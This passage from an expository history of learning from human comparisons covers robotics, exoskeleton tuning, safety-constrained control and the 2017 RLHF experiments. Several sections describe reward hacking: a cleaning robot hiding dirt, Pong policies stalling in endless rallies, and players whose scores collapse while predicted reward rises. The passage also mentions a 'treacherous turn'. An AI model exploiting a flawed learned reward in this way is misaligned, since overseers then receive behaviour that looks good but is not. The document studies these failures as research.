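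Akrour and colleagues scored each run from the robot's own log. Their program groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum of those shares. Suppose a robot spends 60 per cent of a run moving freely, 30 per cent turning and 10 per cent pressed against a wall, and the weights are 1, 0 and −2. The run scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The program can learn the negative weight without a label for the third cluster, because runs with a lot of it tend to lose comparisons. The order of events doesn't affect the score, so the method keeps the old assumption that a sequence is worth the sum of its steps. Akrour and colleagues recognised that an expert might dislike a run because of one fragment of it, but left that for later work.

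Much of the method came from work on search engines and recommender systems. Akrour and colleagues fitted the weights with the Ranking SVM, citing Joachims, and adapted their way of choosing the next run from research on online recommendation. The program scores each candidate run under every set of weights that agrees with the expert's answers so far. Under each set, it takes the candidate's score or the current best run's score, whichever is higher, and it picks the candidate with the highest average. Suppose two equally likely sets of weights remain, and the current best run scores 5 under both. A cautious variation that scores 6 under both averages 6. A risky one that scores 10 under the first and 1 under the second averages 7.5, so the program tries it. The 1 counts as 5 because the robot can go back to the current best run if the expert dislikes the new one.

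The fields shared researchers as well as formulas. Joachims co-wrote a 2015 paper on learning preferences for robot manipulation, and later robotics researchers cite it alongside Akrour's work.

The 2011 paper tested the approach with one robot in a maze and with two interacting robots. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues used the chemotherapy simulation and a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Their method matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons, although inverse reinforcement learning was given a complete expert demonstration at the start. The "expert" in both tests was a program. In the chemotherapy test, it preferred whichever treatment ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity, the kind of formula the German group had objected to. The figure of 15 therefore shows how quickly the search works when the answers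 are perfectly consistent, but is little guide to how well a tired human would do.

Fürnkranz and colleagues never score a run at all. Their program learns which action is better in each situation:

1. It samples a situation, such as a patient with a given tumour size and toxicity, and takes two possible doses.
2. It simulates ten pairs of treatments. One treatment in each pair starts with the first dose and the other with the second, and both then follow the current policy.
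3. If one dose wins significantly more often, the program records that preference for that situation.
4. It trains a small model for every pair of doses. To choose a dose, it lets these models vote.
5. It repeats the process with the improved policy.

Comparing actions has an advantage even when a good reward exists. The earlier method learns from a situation only if one action is clearly the best. In a pole-balancing exercise with nine possible pushes, one push was clearly the best in only 27 per cent of the sampled situations. At least one pair of pushes differed clearly in 78 per cent, so the comparisons used far more of the data.

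The method requires too many comparisons to ask of a person. Four doses make six pairs, and at ten comparisons per pair, each situation takes 60. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any situation, and Akrour and colleagues had ruled out simulators for swarms. Their design, which learns a score and separately searches for a policy that scores well, is much closer to RLHF, though language-model developers later found their own ways to do without a reward model.

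Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used a third method in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). They assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and tried to infer it. The expert saw two short runs that started from the same situation and picked the better one, while the program chose pairs meant to narrow down the target quickly. Comparing short runs takes the expert less effort than comparing complete ones, and Christiano and colleagues also used short clips in 2017.

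Other researchers asked for ratings. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008, a trainer watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done. The program learns to predict those signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The trainer watches only one behaviour at a time but has to keep a steady standard from one moment to the next, which a comparison doesn't require. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) classifies Knox and Stone's later work as learning from advice, because the human signals in that work supplement a numerical reward.

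### Choosing the question that rules out the most

By 2017, researchers had applied the method to self-driving cars. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out that people find it hard to demonstrate or numerically score an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a robot arm with many joints. In her Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh adds that comparisons can cover situations that rarely appear in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

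Sadigh and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few hand-written features, so the program only has to learn the weights. They use five features: staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading along the road and avoiding the other car. The program models people's answers with the Bradley-Terry model and designs each question to rule out as many weightings as possible.

A version with two features shows how this works. Suppose a passenger cares only about speed and the gap to the car in front, and the two weights are positive and add up to 1. If s is the weight on speed, the weight on the gap is 1 − s, and at first s could be anything from 0 to 1. The program shows two clips:

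| Clip | Speed | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 8s + 2(1 − s) |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4s + 6(1 − s) |

Clip A scores higher if s is above 0.5, and clip B if it is below. If the passenger picks B and never makes mistakes, the program can rule out every value above 0.5, which is half of the range. A good next question splits the remaining values in half. For example, comparing a clip with speed 9 and gap 3 to one with speed 3 and gap 5 shows whether s is above or below 0.25. Ten answers like these would leave less than a thousandth of the original range. If one clip had both the higher speed and the larger gap, it would score higher at every value of s, so the answer would not narrow the range.

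Real passengers make mistakes, so the program lowers the probability of a weighting instead of deleting it. If s is 0.8, clip A scores 6.8 and clip B 4.4, and under the Bradley-Terry model the passenger has an 8 per cent chance of picking B. If s is 0.2, that chance is 92 per cent. If the two weights were equally probable before the passenger picked B, 0.2 is about 11 times as probable as 0.8 afterwards.

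With five features, the program can't draw a line by hand. It keeps a large sample of possible weightings and searches for two trajectories, with the other car moving identically in both, that maximise this quantity:

min { average of 1 − P(A over B), average of 1 − P(B over A) }

Each average is taken over the sampled weightings and measures how much probability one of the two answers would remove. The program maximises the smaller average so that the question is useful whichever answer the person gives. Sadigh proves that, apart from approximation errors, the program will remove at least 95 per cent as much probability as the best possible strategy if it asks about three times as many questions.

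However, the formula tends to favour pairs of clips that the person can hardly tell apart. If the two clips are identical, every weighting predicts an even chance, and both averages come to one half. That is the highest value the formula can reach, even though the answer is worthless. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) replaced the formula with information gain, which discounts the uncertainty that comes from the person's difficulty in answering. The program learned faster in simulation, and people found its questions easier, both in simulation and with a real Fetch robot.

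### From simulated drivers to people

Sadigh first tested her method on a simulated driver with known weights. After 200 questions, the program came close to those weights, and it did better than programs that chose questions from a fixed list or without trying to make them informative. She then asked people ten questions each, and on a seven-point scale they rated driving based on their learned weights higher than driving based on altered ones. Ten questions were enough partly because the program started from a reference set of weights and only adjusted it.

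Most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method can capture one person's taste. Sadigh attributed the similarity to the features and the simulator. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, got a similar result for driving and explained it more simply: the task mostly captures natural driving, and people agree on what that is.

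Bıyık and Sadigh's main concern was waiting time. The earlier method took an average of 79 seconds to compute each driving question and 189 seconds for each question about a simulated swimmer. They cut these averages to about 5.5 and 4 seconds by choosing ten questions at once. Questions chosen together can overlap, so their best method repeatedly finds the two most similar candidates and discards the less informative one. They compared their methods on five simulated tasks, which also included landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball into a basket.

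Ten people then answered 150 questions for the driving and ball-tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough for what Bıyık and Sadigh call "safe and sensible driving", with the speed fixed and the program only steering. But people's preferences differed, and one reward fitted to everybody's answers would have served some of them badly. One participant preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another treated some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. In the tossing task, three people wanted the ball in the red basket. Others wanted it in the green one, and some of those would rather have thrown it far away than into the red.

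Even 70 questions is a lot for four weights. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call learning from comparisons alone "very inefficient" because each answer provides so little information, and they brought back demonstrations to use with comparisons. Using so few weights also works only if the researchers have chosen the right features. If passengers care about sudden braking but no feature measures it, asking more questions won't reveal that.

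### What robotics researchers meant by safety

In the work on swarms and chemotherapy, the problem was getting a usable goal at all, and harm, such as the patient's death, was one thing the goal had to cover. Safety has a much larger place in Sadigh's thesis, where it mostly means physical safety, above all avoiding collisions. One of her sample questions is whether one trajectory is "more safe or less safe" than another, which leaves the person answering to judge what is safe.

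Sadigh also used comparisons to check a learned reward. A self-driving car that predicts a human driver from a learned reward will get some predictions wrong. She used 100 comparisons to estimate how far the learned reward might be from the driver's true one, and set the bound at 0.1. She then searched for the most dangerous thing the human could do that was still consistent with an error of that size. The controller narrowly passed in a lane change, where the cars stayed safe until the error reached 0.11, but failed at an intersection, where an error of 0.025 was enough to cause a violation. The test depends on the estimated bound, for which the thesis gives a confidence level of only 0.74, and it finds dangerous cases without removing them. In a separate part of the thesis, Sadigh sought guarantees through formal methods, which derive a controller from explicit logical requirements.

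Bıyık and Sadigh warn that anyone using their method on a safety-critical system would first have to make sure that the method doesn't try unsafe inputs. They also report an "alignment metric", but it only measures how close the learned weights are to a simulated user's true weights. It equals 1 when the two sets of weights are in exactly the same proportions.

The work was nevertheless connected to AI safety research. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2017 driving paper, had co-written *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* the year before. Bıyık and Sadigh thank the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on risks from AI, for a grant. The institute's *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023) describes a $250,000 award to Sadigh for learning rewards from comparisons made by a varied group of people and testing how robust the results are.

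The reasons researchers gave for the method were also changing. Wirth and colleagues, who included members of both the French and German groups, list four problems with handwritten rewards. The first is reward hacking, for which they cite a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Their example is a cleaning robot that covers up dirt so its camera can't see it. The other three are close to the older complaints: a reward has to guide the learner as well as define the goal, some events would need an infinite penalty, and nobody knows how to trade one aim against another.

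Wirth and colleagues also noted that, to prevent major accidents, a program might need to give more weight to comparisons that involve high-risk trajectories. But all the methods they surveyed weighted every comparison equally, so preferring one run because the other ended in a crash counted no more than choosing between two harmless routes.

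## How did control engineers combine human comparisons with safety guarantees?

Control engineers used human comparisons to choose a controller's settings, such as the length of an exoskeleton's steps, and mostly tried to prevent falls and collisions by other means. Two groups developed this approach. One brought the comparison method over from search engines, and the other wanted an easier way to tune industrial controllers.

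### From search results to walking

Yisong Yue, who had worked on dueling bandits for search engines with Thorsten Joachims, was at the California Institute of Technology by 2017. There, Sui, Yue and Burdick used the idea to treat paralysed patients in *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces* (2017). Electrical pulses from electrodes implanted over the lower spinal cord can help such patients stand, but the best pattern differs from one patient to another, and the electrodes allow about 43 million configurations. Neither motion-capture video nor recordings of muscle activity reliably measured how well someone stood, but the clinicians watching could say which of two attempts in a session was better.

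Nobody can test 43 million patterns, so the program lets each comparison count for similar patterns too. It measures the similarity of two patterns by the correlation between their electric fields. If pattern A beats pattern B and their fields correlate at 0.2, an untried pattern whose field correlates at 0.9 with A's and 0.3 with B's gets credit for 0.92 of a win. Sui and colleagues report that the program helped patients stand with their full weight on their legs. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a 2018 survey, reports that it did as well as specialist physicians.

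Yue and Burdick then joined the engineer Aaron Ames to work on Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that walks for its wearer without crutches. Engineers had already calculated a library of walking patterns, or gaits, that should be stable according to their model of the machine, so the wearer only had to find the most comfortable one. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019), three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. They compared each gait only with the one before, because they had trouble remembering more than two, and they could also ask for longer or shorter steps. Afterwards they tried three step lengths that the program had rated high, middling and low, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the predicted order, which had a 1 in 216 chance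 of happening if they had ranked at random.

A larger study, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), adjusted six features of the gait at once. Ten values for each would make a million gaits, so at every step the program searched only the gaits along a random line through the current best one, plus those already tried. Six able-bodied people each tried 30 gaits, then compared the gait the program rated best with four random ones. It won all four comparisons for four people, three for another and only one for the last, a total of 20 out of 24. Random gaits are a weak baseline, however.

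The six people also had different preferences. A formula that rewards dynamic stability predicted every choice made by two of them, but only one in eight of a third person's choices. That person's choices all fitted a formula that rewards static stability, in which the body's weight stays above the feet. Nobody in either study was paralysed, and Tucker and colleagues expected people with paraplegia to prefer different things. They also noted that a user's preferences may change over time.

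The exoskeleton papers borrowed some of the search researchers' evidence as well as their algorithms. Both cite the 2005 eye-tracking study by Joachims and colleagues to support the claim that people's comparisons are more reliable than numerical scores. That study was about clicks and did not ask anyone for numerical scores, so it supports the claim only loosely. To model errors in the comparisons, the 2019 program used a bell curve, as Thurstone had, and the 2020 program used the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model because it performed better in tests.

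Comfort and safety began to overlap when researchers wanted to learn a wearer's opinion of every gait, not just find the best one, because this meant trying some bad gaits. In *ROIAL* (2020), Li, Tucker and colleagues asked three non-disabled people to rate each gait on an ordered scale and compare it with the previous one. The lowest label marked gaits that felt unsafe or uncomfortable, and the program was designed to avoid similar ones, though Li and colleagues considered an occasional bad gait tolerable. Their co-authors included Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh, so researchers from the search and robotics lines of work were collaborating by then.

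### Tuning a controller with fifty test runs

The second group started from the trial-and-error tuning of cost functions that Obermayer and Muckler had described in 1965. In *Preference-based MPC calibration*, Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) relied on the designer's judgement but no longer tried to turn it into a formula. They worked on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and picks the commands that minimise a cost while obeying stated limits. An engineer still has to decide how far ahead the controller plans, how often it replans and how heavily it penalises abrupt changes.

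Their tuning loop uses an algorithm called GLISp, which Bemporad and Piga had introduced in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions* (2019):

1. The program picks ten settings at random. The engineer runs the controller with each and compares the results.
2. The program fits a smooth cost to these answers, so that preferred settings have a lower cost.
3. It picks the setting with the lowest value of "predicted cost − 0.3 × novelty". Novelty is zero for settings it has already tried and grows with distance from them.
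4. The engineer runs the controller with that setting and says whether the result is better than, worse than or as good as the best so far.
5. The program returns to step 2 until it has used all 50 runs.

The fitting step penalises wrongly ordered pairs as Joachims's Ranking SVM does, but Zhu and colleagues credit support vector machines in general, not his work.

Each comparison needs a new run of the machine, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous. In Zhu and colleagues' first example, a chemical reactor had to move to a new concentration within two days. They simulated the reactor, but 50 runs on a real one could have taken 100 days. They cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and say that many preference-based reinforcement learning methods need too many experiments and comparisons.

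For the reactor, they also wrote a scoring formula and let a program optimise it without a human. The two controllers performed about equally well, but writing the formula had taken several rounds of trial and error, guided by the engineer's preferences. In the second example, a simulated car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour had to overtake a slower one. The researchers failed to find a formula that worked for this task, but 49 comparisons produced a controller they considered satisfactory. Mengjia Zhu, the paper's first author, was the judge in both examples, and nobody independent assessed the results.

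This version did not handle safety separately. The engineer stopped a run that became unsafe and marked it as worse. If two early runs were both unstable, she could prefer the one that lasted longer.

### Asking separately whether a run is acceptable

In *C-GLISp*, Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021) split the engineer's judgement into three questions: whether a run is feasible, whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is better than the best one so far. In the driving example, a run was infeasible if the car hit the other vehicle or swerved back and forth, or if the controller took longer than the time available to calculate a command. It was satisfactory if the car also stayed within five metres of its original line while overtaking and drove steadily the rest of the time.

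The program estimates the chance that an untried setting is feasible from the labels on nearby settings, and does the same for satisfaction. It then picks the setting with the lowest value of

predicted cost − novelty + (1 − chance feasible) + ½ (1 − chance satisfactory)

The labels therefore discourage bad settings without ruling them out. For example, ignoring novelty and satisfaction, a setting with a predicted cost of 0.1 and a 20 per cent chance of being feasible has a total of 0.9, while one with a predicted cost of 0.85 and a 90 per cent chance has a total of 0.95. The program tries the first because its total is lower, despite its predicted 80 per cent chance of failure. The program also reduces the penalties when its predictions of the labels have been poor, so it is least cautious when its estimate of the limits is least reliable. It also still chooses the first ten settings at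 random. These failures are harmless in a simulation, but on a road they could be crashes.

The extra questions helped. Zhu and colleagues tested C-GLISp on mathematical problems with a simulated teacher. On one problem with complicated limits, its final answer was feasible in 96 of 100 attempts, compared with 66 for GLISp and 33 for another preference-based method. But its caution also made near-optimal answers less likely, since 28 of GLISp's attempts ended within 5 per cent of the best feasible value and none of C-GLISp's did. A later version, *GLISp-r* (2022), added a guarantee that the search converges, but not that test runs do no damage.

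### Keeping a machine inside a safe set

A control barrier function offers stronger protection. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), by Ames and other control engineers, sets out the theory. The engineer writes a function h of the machine's state x that is positive or zero when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot that must stay half a metre from a wall, h could be its distance from the wall in metres minus 0.5. The safe set is every state for which h(x) ≥ 0. The engineers define safety as forward invariance of this set, which means that a machine that starts inside the set never leaves it.

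To keep the machine inside, the controller may only use commands v that satisfy the barrier inequality:

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)v] ≥ −α h(x)

Here f describes how the machine moves without a command, and g describes how a command changes that motion. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The safety margin can shrink no faster than a rate proportional to what is left of it. With α = 2, a robot 1.5 metres from the wall has a margin of 1 metre and may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 0.6 metres the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at half a metre the robot must not approach at all. Even if the robot always approaches as fast as the rule allows, its margin after t seconds is the starting margin times exp(−αt), which never reaches zero.

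The same argument works for any positive α. A larger α makes the robot less cautious, but the robot still stays inside the safe set if the model is exact. Engineers could therefore use people's comparisons to choose α without weakening the guarantee.

### A four-legged robot among obstacles

Real robots slip and misjudge distances, so engineers add safety margins to the inequality. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, used this version:

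∇h · [f + gv] − φ‖∇h · g‖² − a − b‖v‖ ≥ −α h

The φ term allows for disturbances, such as legs that don't move exactly as commanded, and a and b allow for errors in the measured positions of obstacles. At each moment, a filter replaces the ordinary controller's command with the closest one that satisfies the inequality. Theory gives values of a and b large enough for the worst case, but in simulation a robot using them stayed safe but got no closer to its goal.

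Cosner and colleagues therefore let a user tune α, φ, a and b, which had 13,310 possible combinations. In each round, a dog-sized robot, the Unitree A1, tried three combinations. The user compared their performance and labelled each one safe or unsafe. After 30 rounds in simulation, with the obstacles' measured positions wrong by 10 centimetres, the robot could walk between them with what the paper calls "only minor safety violations". The user was satisfied after seven more rounds in a laboratory and three on grass outdoors. The researchers also tried the final settings on other arrangements of obstacles. The trials show that the method works, but the researchers did not compare it with the usual practice of hand tuning by an expert.

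### How far preference and safety stayed apart

The user gave separate answers about performance and safety, but the program fitted one score to both. It treated a combination as unsafe if its score fell below a threshold, so winning a comparison also made a combination look safer. C-GLISp instead learns a separate function for feasibility.

Cosner and colleagues also used "unsafe" in a mild sense, to mean "not catastrophic but undesirable", reasoning that the barrier function gives some protection whatever the settings. Yanan Sui, who led the spinal cord study, had co-written earlier, stricter work on safe exploration, in which a program must never try an action below a safety threshold because the result could be catastrophic. Cosner and colleagues' program tried a combination if its estimated score, minus half a standard deviation, was above the threshold. On the program's own estimates,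 a combination could pass this test with almost a 31 per cent chance of being unsafe.

The comparisons also affected the guarantee itself, because they were used to choose α and φ. With disturbances of size δ, the guarantee is only that h stays at or above −δ²/(4φα), rather than at or above zero. In the laboratory, the user preferred α = 4 and φ = 0.6, so a disturbance of size 1 could push h down to −0.10. Outdoors, the user preferred α = 5 and φ = 0.1, which lowers the limit to −0.5, nearly five times as far below zero. Both limits also assume that a and b are big enough. The worst-case estimate for b was 0.485, but the program searched only from 0 to 0.05, so its choices never met the theorem's stated conditions. The evidence for the final settings therefore comes mainly from the trials rather than the proof. Missing the conditions doesn't make the robot unsafe, since they are stricter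 than necessary and a larger a can make up for some of the difference.

Cosner and colleagues write that they relax the requirements of a provably safe but conservative controller. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a software toolbox paper written in part by four of the same researchers, describes the experiment as tuning the robot "while still preserving safety guarantees". Someone who read only the second paper would think the safety proof covered the preference-tuned controller more fully than it did.

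Any such proof also depends on a model of the robot. The barrier function modeled the four-legged robot as a point that rolls forward and turns, and relied on a separate walking controller to follow its commands to within a fixed error. The robot had to find the obstacles with its cameras, and the inequality would not include any that it missed. Control engineers are still working on this weakness, for example in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025).

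Engineers also have to specify the barrier function h. This is easy for a wall or a box on the floor, whose position and size can be measured. It is much harder for a gait that frightens the wearer, which is why the exoskeleton researchers asked for labels instead. Even when the safe set is clearly defined, a suitable barrier function may not exist, and *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) analyses one kind of reason for this.

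By then, these engineers had picked up some of the language of AI safety. Cosner and colleagues warn that badly defined rewards often lead to "reward hacking", and cite the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, as Wirth and colleagues had. The 2019 exoskeleton paper also cites it, for the more general point that people find it hard to specify numerical scores or give demonstrations. Both groups of engineers used it to argue against writing rewards by hand. Neither discussed whether a program could also exploit errors in a score learned from comparisons. They had less reason to worry about this than chatbot developers, because their programs chose only a few numbers within fixed ranges and a person watched the result of each choice.

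## What did AI safety researchers want from the method in 2017?

AI safety researchers wanted to show that people's judgements could affordably train a modern learning system. They expected the method to fail eventually, for instance when people could no longer understand what they were judging. But few other researchers would work on these failures while they thought the basic method was impractical.

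Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. Like the robotics researchers, they complained that nobody can write a reward for many everyday tasks. They also linked reward hacking to wider concerns that AI systems' objectives could diverge from human values, so they aimed to align the two. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, presents it as a step towards safe AI because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour.

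### Why the cost of feedback mattered

Christiano explains his reasons more fully in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Since 2015, he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to stop it, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 weren't interested in these problems because they thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on.

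Christiano had argued in *Efficient feedback*, an early post on the website Arbital, that the expense of human feedback was already holding back experiments on controlling AI. One remedy was to train an "evaluator" to predict people's ratings while training the main system on those predictions. He suggested that comparisons might work better than scores, because a rating scale needs constant adjustment as a system improves. His running example was a program that answers questions in ordinary language.

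When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using a simulated teacher to show that the amount of feedback the method needed was practical. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

Christiano wrote this account six years later, partly to answer critics who thought research on RLHF had done more harm than good, so he had a reason to stress that he had always seen RLHF as a first step. But the Arbital post supports what he says about cost, and by the end of 2018 he had co-written two papers on what to do when people cannot judge a system's behaviour directly.

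### Three processes running at once

The 2017 method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulated world and learns by trial and error to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from recordings of the policy and shows them to a person in pairs. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
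3. The program updates its reward models to fit the answers, which changes the reward that the policy is trying to earn.

A tie counts as half a win for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person can't compare. To predict the other answers, it puts the clips' total predicted rewards, R_A and R_B, into the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time:

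P(A over B) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))) + 0.05

When A scores one point higher than B, the allowance for error lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.71. When the gap is ten points, it lowers the probability from more than 0.9999 to 0.95. The allowance matters most when someone presses the wrong key. If a person picks B despite a ten-point gap, the ordinary loss is 10, and the program will change its scores a good deal to reduce it. With the allowance, the loss from a single answer can't exceed 3.

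The program usually fits three reward models, each to a different random sample of the answers, and averages their rescaled predictions. To choose questions, it draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and asks about the pairs for which the models' predictions differ most. It would pick a pair for which the models give clip A a 90, 50 and 20 per cent chance of winning over one for which all three give 50 per cent. It therefore avoids pairs of identical clips, which Sadigh's formula for self-driving cars would have favoured. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation, though, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

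### What came from robotics

Christiano and colleagues openly acknowledged their debts. They wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. The differences are mostly in scale:

| | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | Complete runs | Short runs from the same situation | Clips of one to two seconds, usually from different situations |
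| What gives the score | A weighted sum of features | Closeness to an imagined target policy | A neural network that reads the robot's state or the game screen |
| Who judges | A program | A program | Contractors, the researchers or a program |

The neural network removed the need to choose features in advance, a requirement that had limited earlier methods to small problems. (Christiano and colleagues describe Akrour's features as hand-coded, although Akrour's 2011 program formed its own by grouping sensor readings.) Short clips saved people's time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's method had used, in less than ten times as much human time. In tests with a simulated teacher, the program also learned much more per comparison from clips than from single frames.

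Christiano and colleagues cite no research on search engines or recommender systems. They credit the formula to Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, though recommender researchers had been training on nearly the same loss since 2009. Akrour is an indirect link to search research, having fitted scores with Joachims's Ranking SVM, but Christiano and colleagues didn't use that part of his method. The links to alignment research are more direct. They describe their method as a special case of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in which the human can act only by stating preferences, and Christiano and Amodei both co-wrote the 2016 paper on AI safety that engineers later cited when arguing against handwritten rewards.

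### What the contractors had to do

Contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips for each task, spending three to five seconds on each pair. They knew nothing about the algorithm and did not choose the goal. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and a guide explained what counted as better. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, better meant moving to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. Before comparing clips of an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes.

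These instructions made the usual assumptions about people closer to true. Because the contractors had a written goal, their answers could be pooled without much worry about differences in taste. They were also told to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the player had got there, which suits a score that adds up rewards step by step. The experiments therefore tested whether people could pass on a goal they had been given, rather than whether the program could discover what people themselves wanted, as the exoskeleton studies did.

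Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that could have revealed the goal. They blacked out the score on the game screens, and they kept simulations running after the robot fell over, because the program could have learned from an early ending that falling is bad.

### Robots, games and a backflip

The first tests used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of moving bodies. Each task already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the learning system and used only to measure the results. After 700 human comparisons, the system did nearly as well on most tasks as one trained on the real reward. The researchers also tried a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the simulated teacher's to equally useful, depending on the task. On one task they were more useful, apparently because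 people had been told to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright, which helped it learn to walk.

With 1,400 answers from the simulated teacher, the system did slightly better than one trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward guided the policy more smoothly because it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

Seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. People's answers usually worked about as well as the simulated teacher's or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer answers from the simulated teacher. In the driving game Enduro, people did better than the simulated teacher because they rewarded any progress towards overtaking, while a system learning by ordinary trial and error rarely passed another car. In Qbert, the system trained on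 human feedback never finished the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

The results with human feedback came from a single training run per task, while the other results were averages over several runs. An author supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks because time was short. The comparison between people and the simulated teacher is therefore rough, but the experiments show that non-experts could train systems of this kind.

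The best-known result was a backflip, for which there was no existing reward to check against. Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do it from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours. OpenAI reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and that the result was "a lot less elegant". The researchers also taught a simulated cheetah to run on one leg and an Enduro car to keep level with the traffic. They gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and offered videos as evidence, so these demonstrations show what the method can do when experts give the feedback.

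The costs given in a footnote may be the most important figures for Christiano's purpose. Training an Atari player cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Human judgement was therefore no longer far more expensive than computing. The program needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of the policy's behaviour because the reward model could score the rest.

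### What happened when the feedback stopped

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training. In the table-tennis game Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

The simulated teacher answered every question correctly in this test, so human error did not cause the failure. The reward model was trained only on clips from early in training, when the policy played badly, and it captured only part of what makes good play. As Leike, Martic and Legg explain, the policy then reaches situations on which nobody has given feedback. If the reward model overestimates the reward there, the policy learns to reach those situations more often. This is reward hacking of a learned reward,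 the possibility that control engineers had not discussed. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested this more directly. The researchers froze reward models that had already trained successful players and used them to train new players from scratch. The frozen models did not help significantly in any of nine games, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In three games, the new players did much worse than the original ones, and their scores collapsed while their predicted reward kept rising. When the reward model kept learning alongside the player, Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in the score but no lasting reward hacking, because new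 comparisons could correct the reward model soon after the player began to exploit it.

They suggest that keeping a human in the training loop is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games. However, most of their experiments used a simulated teacher, which knows the real score and can't be fooled. These experiments are good evidence that continuing feedback works when the teacher recognises reward hacking, but they don't show what happens when the teacher is fooled. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind return to updating the reward model and the policy together, this time for language models, to make better use of feedback.

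Ibarz and colleagues found that comparisons alone were not enough for some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where players must explore for a long time before they score, the system made no progress without expert demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random, because choosing clips on which the models disagreed brought no improvement and slowed the updates.

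Human feedback led to clearly worse results than the simulated teacher's in three games and better results in only one. Some judges tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the player headed in a promising direction. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the player kept repeating the approved movement and got nowhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalised the player's death, although dying doesn't lower the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues counted this as a misalignment with the true reward. Using the game score as the standard made success easy to measure, but it also meant treating some real human preferences, such as staying alive, as mistakes.

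### When the judge can't tell

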